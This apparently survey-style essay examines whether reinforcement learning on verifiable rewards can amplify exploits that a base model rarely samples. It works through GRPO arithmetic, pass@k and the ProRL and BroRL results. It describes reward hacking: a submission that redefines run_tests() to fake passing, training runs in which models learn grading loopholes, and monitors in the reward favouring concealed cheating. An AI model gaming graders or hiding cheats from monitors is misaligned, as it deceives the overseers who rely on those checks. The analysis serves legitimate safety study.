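# Whether reinforcement learning can find exploits that a base model almost never samples

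## How reinforcement learning depends on what the model samples

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a prompt several times, a scoring rule rates the answers, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. Its dependence on the model's own attempts raises the question of whether training can find a flaw in the scoring rule that the model's answers almost never exploit.

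Suppose a coding model is trained on prompts that each ask for a function. A grading program runs the submitted file against a set of tests and returns a reward of 1 if they all pass. The grader calls a routine named run_tests(), but a submission can define its own routine with that name that reports success whatever the function does. A model that wrote this would receive full reward on every prompt without solving any of them. Suppose also that before training, the model writes it once in a hundred thousand attempts. Training can reward the exploit only if the model samples it during the run. A single sample would earn a reward and make the exploit slightly more likely, and it may then become more common as training continues.

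*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 real training runs on LeetCode programming tasks with known loopholes in the grading. It found that a model that showed little cheating at the start could still discover a loophole and quickly come to exploit it more often.

The base model is the model after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. (Some studies begin from a model that has already had further training, which is better called the "starting model".) A rollout is one complete sampled attempt, from the prompt to the final output. A reward is verifiable when a program can compute it by checking the rollout, for example by comparing a final answer or running tests. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025)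 started much of the current dispute by finding that base models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts. It describes the usual form of RLVR, in which the checker returns 1 or 0 and the algorithm learns only from samples that the current model generates. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, a person or a stronger model writes the examples, so the model can learn a trick that it would never have produced itself.

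The rollouts come from the current model, which differs slightly from the base model after the first update. Behavior that was rare for the base model may therefore be less rare for the current one.

### One update, with numbers

Most of the studies in this area use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of rollouts and scores them. To get each rollout's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. All the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a rollout get the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by shifting any token's probability. A KL penalty, which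 some developers leave out, discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy.

With 8 rollouts and one success, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about −0.38. If the one success used the run_tests() trick, the trick gets the +2.65, because the checker returned 1 and the algorithm has no other information about it.

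With 8 failures every reward equals the average. All the advantages are zero and the prompt teaches nothing on that step, however close one of the attempts may have come. (A KL penalty would still pull the model slightly towards its reference copy, but that contains no news about the task.)

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
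| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column measures how strongly the prompt as a whole updates the model. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the group's standard deviation times the contrast between the successful and failed rollouts. A lone success in a group of 8 therefore gets a lot of credit, but the prompt's total update is about two thirds of what an even split would give. In a group of 64, the size DeepSeekMath used, a lone success would have an advantage of +7.9, and the standard deviation would be only 0.12. Dr. GRPO, a variant, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the lone success in 8 has an advantage of only +0.875. Rare successes therefore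 count for relatively more under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO, but both need at least one success in the group.

If seven rollouts solve the task properly and the eighth redefines run_tests(), all eight get a reward of 1. Their advantages are then zero, as in the bottom row of the table, so training doesn't reinforce the trick. Training reinforces it most on prompts where the proper attempts fail.

Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward are common. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. At a group size of 8, 44% of the problems would yield no update on a given draw, and at a group size of 64, 17% still would. The DAPO algorithm discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has mixed ones. This avoids wasted updates but requires more sampling, and it can't extract a signal from attempts that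 all failed. Other methods compare each reward with a fixed constant, so eight failures do produce an update. That update makes the eight failures less likely, but it can't reinforce a success because none was sampled.

The model's behaviour on a prompt can change even when that prompt's own rollouts yield no update, because all prompts share one set of parameters. The simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to their runs includes this effect by letting outcomes on one training prompt shift the predicted behaviour on others. Once an exploit earns its first reward on one programming task, it can become more likely on tasks where no rollout has yet contained it.

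### Measuring what a model can reach

The standard yardstick is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent samples passes the check. If a single sample passes with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a behaviour with p = 1%, pass@1 is 1%, but pass@256, the chance that it appears at least once in 256 samples, is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar increase for Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. A version with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 77.5% with 100.

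Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k, and the two obvious ways of doing it are poor. Drawing exactly k samples and noting whether any passed gives a bare yes or no for each problem, which is very noisy. Estimating p from a larger batch and putting it into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, because the formula bends: an underestimate of p costs more than an equal overestimate gains. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

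1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible batches of k, out of the n samples in hand, that contain at least one success, and on average it comes out exactly right. The difference isn't trivial. With 2 successes in 200 samples, the plug-in formula puts pass@100 at 63% and the unbiased estimator puts it at 75%.

Two limits of the measure matter for rare behaviour. First, when c is zero, the estimator gives zero for every k up to n and no estimate for larger k. A model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem fails all 64 attempts more than half the time, so some of the Big-Math problems with no recorded success are probably hard but solvable. Second, an average success rate doesn't show how successes are spread across prompts. An average of 1% over a hundred prompts could mean 1% on each, or 100% on one prompt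 and zero on the rest. Pass@256 averaged over the prompts is about 92% in the first case and 1% in the second.

### Strict and effective support

The support of a model is the set of outputs it can produce. The dispute over whether training "expands" the support gets confused unless one says how likely an output must be to count. A language model picks each token by scoring every entry in its vocabulary and converting the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has some probability at every step, and so does every text, including a flawless proof and the run_tests() trick. In this strict sense, the base model's support already contains every text, so training can't add to it.

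Yue and colleagues and their critics disagree about effective support, meaning the outputs likely enough to turn up within a stated number of samples. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of samples, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, and they base their argument on budgets of 128 to 1,024 samples. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) define a model's "empirical support" as the correct outputs whose probability exceeds a cutoff ε, which they tie to what finite sampling can detect. Reweighting then means making behaviour already above the cutoff more frequent, and expansion means raising successful behaviour from below the cutoff to above it.

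The probability of an exploit has to be measured for the behaviour, not the exact text, because almost any particular long text falls below any practical cutoff. A 500-token program whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.6 each has a probability of around 10^−111 as an exact string, even if the model writes some version of that program every time. Wu and colleagues therefore group together all the reasoning that leads to the same verified answer. For an exploit, the equivalent measure is the share of rollouts that contain the trick in any wording.

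Whether an exploit appears in a model's samples depends on the number of samples and on the prompt. An exploit with a rate of one in 100,000 has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 256 test samples, but a training run of a million rollouts would contain about ten instances if the rate stayed constant. Chen and colleagues show three short programming problems that the same model passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Mentioning the grader in the prompt could plausibly change the rate of a grading exploit by as much.

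Temperature, the setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before each token is drawn, also affects how often an exploit is sampled. Suppose an exploit depends on one choice between two tokens, and the model gives the necessary token a probability of 1% at temperature 1.0. At 0.6, that probability falls to about 0.05%, or one in 2,100. Yue and colleagues ran their own training experiments at 1.0 and their main evaluations at 0.6. Their choice was reasonable, since the base model's answers deteriorate above 1.0 and both models do well at 0.6, but a count of rare behaviour at the lower setting can understate how often it will appear in training. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, as did Chen and colleagues. This keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and sets the rest to zero. In the two-token example, it would remove the exploit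 altogether, and no number of evaluation samples would reveal it. An estimate of an exploit's rate before training should therefore use the sampling settings that training will use.

### Exploits and safeguards

An exploit, or reward hack, is an output that earns reward by defeating the check instead of doing the intended task. A safeguard is anything meant to stop or catch unwanted behaviour, including a grader and its tests, a sandbox (a sealed environment for running a model's code), a monitor that reads the model's outputs, and the refusals that developers train into a model.

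Reinforcement learning puts direct pressure on whatever stands between an output and its reward. A test suite always stands there, a sandbox wall does if the answer key is on the other side, and a monitor does once a developer subtracts reward for flagged rollouts. Deng and colleagues give this as a reason for caution about putting monitors in the reward, because a rollout that cheats without being flagged then scores better than one that cheats openly, so training can favour concealment. A model's trained refusals and scruples are under the same pressure whenever they reduce its reward during training.

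Other safeguards never affect the reward. A refusal to help with a dangerous chemistry question never comes up in a run of programming tasks, and a monitor that watches only the finished product doesn't affect any update. Training can weaken these safeguards only by generalisation, when a habit rewarded in one setting carries over to another. Habits do sometimes carry over between coding tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models on LeetCode problems after RLVR in a separate environment, and in the worst model, 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models in hackable coding environments and measured them on held-out tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating or by special-casing the tests. Earlier training meant to give the models a good character did not prevent the cheating.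 Both results concern carry-over from one kind of coding task to another, and these tasks are much more alike than coding and chemistry.

People often treat two questions as one. The first is whether training reaches new solutions or only raises the frequency of solutions the base model already produces at realistic sampling budgets. The evidence on this comes mostly from correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The second is whether the answer also holds for exploits, and it might not. A correct solution usually serves one problem, while a trick like run_tests() works on every prompt that shares the grader, so the model has many more chances to find it during training. An exploit can also be a few lines long, while a proof takes pages. However, a developer may have already trained the model against cheating, whereas developers don't train models against writing correct proofs.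 The measurements are also harder to interpret for exploits. Yue and colleagues treat passing all the unit tests as good evidence that a model can solve a problem, because passing them by guesswork is nearly impossible. That is reasonable for guesses, but an exploit is designed to pass the tests, so a pass@k count includes it as a solution.

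## The case that training mostly reweights what the base model already samples

The claim that training mostly reweights what the base model already samples rests on a comparison between a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning. Both attempt the same problems hundreds of times, and researchers count the problems that each solves at least once. If training taught the model new solutions, the trained version should solve problems that the base model never does. Yue and colleagues made this comparison in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

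### The crossing curves

In mathematics, the base models were Llama-3.1-8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues compared them with models that other groups had released after applying RLVR directly to those base models. Most of the trained models came from GRPO with a reward only for the right final answer. The problems ranged from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to 30 hard competition questions (AIME 2024). Base and trained models received the same prompt without worked examples. This probably handicaps the base models, which often format their answers badly without them. Each model had 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the small, hard ones.

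The trained model does better with a single attempt, but the base model's pass@k curve climbs more steeply and overtakes the trained model's somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32B base model is about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the strongest trained models start with a lead of up to 30 points but lose it as k grows. The curves also cross in programming, where the starting models had already undergone instruction tuning or distillation, and on mathematics problems with images.

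Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition-style problems, and held back another 821 for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
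| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The single-attempt score on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by three points. Five other algorithms gave similar results, although one of them, Reinforce++, ended about half a point above the base model at pass@256 on all three problem sets. Early in training, pass@256 hardly changes. The clearer losses come later, which is why some critics attribute them to overtraining.

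The size of the run helps explain why coverage did not grow. Each step used 8 rollouts on each of 128 problems, so over 450 steps the model attempted each training problem about 230 times. A solution with a probability of one in 10,000 per attempt had about a 2% chance of appearing even once, unless progress on other problems made it more likely.

Yue and colleagues tested some explanations for the narrowing. Training makes a model's answers less varied, so they raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. The trained model did slightly better but still trailed the base model at large k. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a small KL penalty, which might be expected to preserve the base model's range, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

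### Whether the trained model's solutions are new

A trained model could solve fewer problems in total and still solve some new ones, but two comparisons found almost none. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solves 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solves 19, and all 19 are among those 23. In a stretch of about fifty problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solves 23 and the trained version solves 20. Both solve the same 19, so the trained version gained one problem and lost four.

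Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also compared the models' answers by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a given model, averaged over its tokens. A perplexity of 2 means the tokens had a typical probability of one half. For each of two AIME problems, the researchers sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from its trained version. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the likelier of the base model's own answers. The researchers conclude that the base model already samples the reasoning the trained model uses.

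Two problems are weak evidence for that conclusion, and perplexity can hide a rare step in a long answer. If a 1,000-token answer depends on one step with a probability of one in 100,000 and is otherwise routine, that step raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 1%. With an exploit like run_tests(), the unlikely part may be the decision to try it at all, which would barely raise the perplexity of the full rollout.

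Distillation trains a smaller model on answers written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model's pass@k is well above the base model's at every k. This shows that pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, so a flaw in the metric can't fully explain why RLVR showed no such expansion in these tests.

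That comparison was between a strong teacher's data and a modest training run. Wu and colleagues ran a more closely matched one, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single mathematics dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. In total across six benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem, fine-tuning gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112.

### Counting gains and losses

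Wu and colleagues make the same comparison on models that other groups had trained, sorting problems into four categories. "Preservation" means that both the starting model and the trained model find a correct answer, "expansion" that only the trained model does, "shrinkage" that only the starting model does, and "out of support" that neither does. They sample far more than Yue and colleagues, with 4,096 or 8,192 attempts for most of the mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 for science, programming, logic and factual questions.

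The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, give the gains as a share of the problems the starting model missed and the losses as a share of those it solved.

| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves | Gained, of those missed | Lost, of those solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
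| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

ProRL-1.5B-v2 is the most interesting row because it came from an unusually long training run meant to take the model beyond its starting point. It gained 48 problems and lost 175. An earlier version, ProRL-1.5B-v1, solves 25 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (83.3%) within 8,192 attempts, while its starting model solves 28 (93.3%). *The Invisible Leash* shares four of its seven authors with ProRL, so these results don't come from a rival group.

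The starting models could already solve nearly everything the trained models can: 98% for ProRL-1.5B-v2 and about 99% for the 7B and 14B models. The claim that losses outweigh gains is much less firm, because it depends on how one counts. The starting models solved most of the problems, so they had far more to lose than to gain. The 7B and 14B models gained a larger share of the problems their starting models couldn't solve than they lost of the problems their starting models could.

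About 10% of the problems OLMo-2-1B solves after training are new, so it looks like an exception to the first claim too, but its results aren't directly comparable with the others. Wu and colleagues gave it only 256 attempts per problem, which makes it much easier for a problem to count as a gain, and its starting model had already had preference training. With so few attempts, chance also produces many apparent gains and losses. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average both before and after training, that problem has a 23% chance of counting as a gain and the same chance of counting as a loss.

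Some clear gains appear in Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles that the table leaves out. Wu and colleagues attribute part of these gains to formatting. When asked for a palindrome, their 1.5B starting model would answer "k h g a g h k", which the checker rejected because of the spaces. Some tasks still showed gains after they rewrote the answer-extraction rules to accept such answers. They also propose that training combines pieces that the starting model already produces separately. In these tasks the starting model rarely succeeds on one attempt, but its pass@k rises steadily with more attempts.

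### Why theory leads one to expect reweighting

Yue and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning should work differently for language models than it did in earlier successes. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play and kept improving without an obvious ceiling. A language model chooses from a far larger set of possible outputs, and they argue that without pretraining it could never find a reward. Pretraining solves this by concentrating the model's samples on sensible text. But a sample far from the model's typical output is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training pushes the model back towards its typical output.

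Wu and colleagues add some mathematics. Suppose training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and a KL penalty with weight λ. If q(y) is the base model's probability of output y and R(y) is its reward, the optimal trained model gives y a probability proportional to

q(y) × exp(R(y) / λ).

With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the weight of every successful output by the same factor, leaves the failures alone, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Successful outputs therefore keep the same proportions relative to one another. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches sampling from the base model and discarding every failure. This is pure reweighting, but it can change probabilities drastically. If a prompt has only one kind of success, with a base probability of one in 100,000, its probability rises above 50% for any λ below about 0.087. Yue and colleagues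 tried a penalty weight of 0.001, well below that threshold.

Under this ideal, the trained model would never lose the ability to solve a problem, since any prompt with some chance of success would end up with a success rate near 100%. The losses in the table must therefore come from real training falling short of the optimum, for example because samples are finite and updates on one prompt affect another. Even if training reweights what the base model samples, it doesn't have to narrow what the model can solve.

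Wu and colleagues also offer two theorems, which are much weaker evidence than the counts. One proves that training cannot reach an output whose probability is exactly zero, but a softmax model has no such outputs. The other extends the result to outputs with a probability below a small cutoff ε. Its proof assumes that training never samples a successful output below the cutoff, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It then shows that the penalties on wrong answers can raise such an output's probability to at most ε × exp(2ηTK), where η is the learning rate, T the length of the output in tokens and K the number of updates. With a cutoff of one in 8,192, a 5,000-token output, 1,000 updates and an η of one in a million, this bound exceeds 1 and so doesn't limit the probability at all, although Wu and colleagues call it negligible because ε is tiny.

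### Known pretraining data, and changes at the first token

All these comparisons infer what a base model "already had" from its samples, because the companies behind most of the models, including Qwen and Llama, have not published their pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on general mathematical text mixed with varying proportions of question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning then amplified one mode of the mixture while the others collapsed. This is the most direct evidence that what training amplifies can come from pretraining, though the models were tiny by current standards. It also shows, as the counts cannot, that the amplified behaviour can be a whole way of answering with a recognisable source in the data.

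Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, examined where in an answer training changes the model's predictions. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on mathematics and on instruction following, where a checker tests whether the answer obeys explicit constraints such as a required format. They then compared the base and trained models' next-token probabilities at each position in answers written by the base models. The difference was largest at the first token, where on AIME problems it was 10 to 107 times as large as in the interior of the answer. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three in 89% to 99% of cases.

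Instruction training was a notable exception, because it made "Answer" the most likely first word on AIME problems, replacing an opening that leads into step-by-step work. The new opening had averaged only 1.9% probability in one base model and 0.4% in the other. After this training, both models solved fewer mathematics problems within 32 attempts. When Wei and colleagues forced the trained models to begin with the old opening, without changing any parameters, the number of problems solved rose again. The models had kept much of their mathematical ability but had stopped beginning their responses in the way that led to it.

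This fits the reweighting view, since an opening with a probability of 0.4% turns up within a few hundred samples. It also shows how much training can change a whole behaviour by changing one early choice. But the finding about the top three tokens is weaker support for the view than it seems. An answer that depends on ten tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has a joint probability of one in ten billion, even if every one of those tokens was among the base model's top three. The position-by-position comparison also used text written by the base models, so it could not measure what the trained models do after text that the base models seldom write. Each training setup had only one run.

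In Wei and colleagues' experiments on sequential training, mathematics training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's single-attempt score on an instruction-following test by 6.5 points but cut the share of prompts solved within 32 attempts by 9.8 points. When instruction training came first, the share of prompts with both successes and failures in 32 attempts fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps of the switch to mathematics, leaving GRPO almost nothing to learn from. An earlier stage of training can therefore put behaviour out of a later stage's reach, and a measurement on the original base model may be out of date by the time a later stage begins.

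### Do lucky guesses inflate the base model's score?

Pass@k for mathematics checks only final answers, so a model with a thousand attempts can get some right through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this explains why base models seem to catch up with RL-trained models. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before it) are correct. An 8B model judged the reasoning in each attempt several times, and they report results under lenient, majority and strict rules for combining the verdicts.

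Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the pairs that Yue and colleagues had used. By ordinary pass@K, the base model again catches up. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stays ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those questions came out after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks the measure makes little difference, and on Minerva the trained model shows no improvement. Wen and colleagues suspect that DAPO's training set, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, prepared the model poorly for Minerva's physics.

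One of Yue and colleagues' own examples shows how hard it can be to judge whether a model's reasoning is correct. They print two base-model answers to AIME questions, chosen by hand from 2,048 samples, as cases of correct reasoning. One reaches the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. A strict judge would reject that answer, even though the base model had clearly found the method.

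Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the reasoning by hand on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed questions that a model could guess, the base model did so for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. Lucky guesses were therefore no more common in the base model, but the AIME sample is far too small to settle the matter, and Yue and colleagues checked 7B models, while Wen and colleagues used 32B ones.

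The better reply is that the pass@k curves of the base and trained models still cross in programming, where a wrong program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues point to a counterexample, AceReason, whose developers reported a persistent lead over its starting model on LiveCodeBench v6 at up to 1,024 attempts. But in Wu and colleagues' data at 2,048 attempts, the 7B version solves 83 of the 131 problems and its starting model solves 84. CoT-Pass@K seems to show a real gain in sound reasoning on hard, recent mathematics, but the evidence comes from 60 problems and one trained model, with another language model as the judge.

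Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding final answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. If α is greater than β, GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive advantage on average, in proportion to the gap. They concede that this condition can fail. An exploit that always passes has a β of 1, while honest attempts at a hard task may pass 30% of the time. By the same algebra, GRPO then favours the exploit over honest work as soon as the model samples it.

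### Limits, and the prediction for exploits

Yue and colleagues confine their claim to "current" RLVR methods and leave open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model. They also suggest that better exploration, or multi-turn tasks in which the model sees the results of its actions, might produce behaviour that the base model does not usually sample. Nearly all the evidence here comes from tasks with a single answer and no feedback along the way, whereas an agent that can open files and read error messages receives new information during the rollout. The largest model in any of these comparisons has 32 billion parameters. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the test on a commercial frontier model because they lack access to its base model.

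If the position holds for exploits, wide sampling of the base model should reveal nearly all the exploits that training will later amplify. ProRL-1.5B-v2's starting model had already solved 98% of what the trained model could solve, and if exploits behave like solutions, a similar share of them should show up in advance. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run gave each problem about 230 attempts but produced some 460,000 rollouts in total, and a trick that works on every problem could have appeared in any of them. A developer should therefore pool samples across prompts and draw roughly as many as training will. If a search of that size found no trace of an exploit that later became common, that would count against the position. An exploit that starts out rare could still become common, depending on how often honest attempts succeed. On a prompt where they succeed 10% of the time, ideal reweighting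 takes an exploit from one rollout in 100,000 to one in 10,000, but where nothing else earns a reward, it takes the exploit to nearly every rollout.

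## The case that longer and broader training reaches new solutions

Yue and colleagues' training run lasted 450 steps, and they left open whether a much longer one would turn out differently. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA have since trained a small reasoning model for thousands of steps. They report in *ProRL* that this "prolonged reinforcement learning" uncovered strategies that the starting model couldn't reach even with extensive sampling. Other researchers attribute the narrowing to too few attempts per prompt, to continued training on problems the model can already solve, or to the fine-tuning that usually precedes reinforcement learning. If any of these explanations is right, the narrowing results from how developers currently train models, and different methods could avoid it.

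### Longer runs and a moving reference

ProRL combines a broad mix of tasks with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The trained model beat its starting model across a wide range of pass@k evaluations, including on tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains depended strongly on how competent the starting model was at the task and on how long training lasted.

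NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a second version, which ran for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and the Reasoning Gym puzzles. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts. If those settings held throughout, 3,000 steps used about 24.6 million rollouts, over fifty times as many as Yue and colleagues' run.

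ProRL also loosens the clipping rule for tokens that the update makes more likely. A 20% cap on the relative change lets a token's probability rise from 50% to 60% in one update, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Raising the cap therefore matters most for unlikely tokens.

The KL penalty becomes a problem in a run this long because it grows as the model moves away from the reference. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.001 and the trained model gives each token it writes about 10% more probability than the reference does. Over an answer of 8,000 tokens, the penalty adds up to about 0.76, which cancels most of the reward of 1 for a right answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives this accumulation as the reason that standard RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps.

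A reset replaces the reference with a copy of the current model, so the penalty drops to zero and then pulls the model towards that copy. In the ideal case, training against a fixed reference can multiply the odds of success on a prompt by at most exp(1/λ), where λ is the penalty's weight, and each reset allows the same multiplication again. If λ allows a factor of 100, a success rate of one in 100,000 can rise to one in 1,000 before the first reset, about 9% before the second, and 91% after it.

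Resets also fix runs that have gone wrong. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related NVIDIA report, describes a run whose scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply when the researchers simply extended it. In other cases, the gains flattened and the distance from the reference suddenly jumped. The researchers restored stability by replacing the reference and clearing the optimizer's memory of past updates.

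ProRL shows that long training can keep improving a model, but the evidence that the model finds new solutions is weaker. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's own checkpoints with thousands of attempts per problem and found few gains and more losses. NVIDIA reports that the trained model's answers share fewer word sequences with pretraining data, but a model can express a familiar method in new words.

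### More attempts per prompt

ProRL eventually stalled too. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from the model after 3,000 steps, raised the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512, and cut the prompts per step from 512 to 128. For comparison, they also continued the ProRL recipe from the same checkpoint. The last row below comes from a longer run in NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

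| Rollouts per prompt | Extra steps | Samples drawn | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
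| 512 | 419 | – | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

The 535-step run with 16 rollouts and the 107-step run with 512 rollouts drew about the same number of samples, but the 512-rollout run scored higher everywhere. The total number of samples therefore can't explain the difference. The number of rollouts per group probably matters, although the 512-rollout run also used a higher learning rate to suit its larger batches.

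Larger groups help because both recipes discard any group in which every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds. The share of samples that survived this filter rose from 41% to 62% with larger groups. If a problem has a 1% success rate, a group of 16 rollouts fails entirely 85% of the time, but a group of 512 does so only 0.6% of the time. At a success rate of one in 1,000, the figures are 98% and 60%. At one in 100,000, even a group of 512 fails entirely 99.5% of the time, so the larger size rarely helps.

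*BroRL* also analyses a single update to a single choice of token. Let Q be the total probability of the correct tokens, N the number of samples and η the learning rate. Then

change in Q = (η/N) × [(R₊ − S)(1 − Q)A + (S − R₋)QB + S(Q·U₋ − (1 − Q)·U₊)].

R₊ and R₋ are the rewards for correct and incorrect tokens. A and B are the sums of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct and incorrect tokens, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the unsampled ones. S is the sum of each sampled token's probability times its reward. The first term comes from reinforcing sampled successes and the second from suppressing sampled failures, and neither can be negative. The third term can reduce Q, but it shrinks as N grows because fewer tokens go unsampled, which is the argument for large groups.

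The second term matters for rare successes because suppressing failures raises the probability of a success even when it was never sampled. But the effect is proportional to Q, so it is tiny when Q is tiny. The accompanying simulation doesn't test that case. It has 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, so about 8% of the first samples are correct even with equal probabilities.

The measured gains are real but small. After roughly 140 hours of training for each recipe, the recipe with larger groups scored 0.33 percentage points higher in single-attempt success across more than 10,000 problem instances. On some benchmarks neither recipe gave consistent gains, and the researchers suspect that 512 rollouts were too few for the harder problems. BroRL shows that ProRL's plateau was not a fixed limit, but single-attempt scores can't show whether the model now solves anything that it previously failed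 in hundreds of attempts.

### When most of the training can only narrow the model

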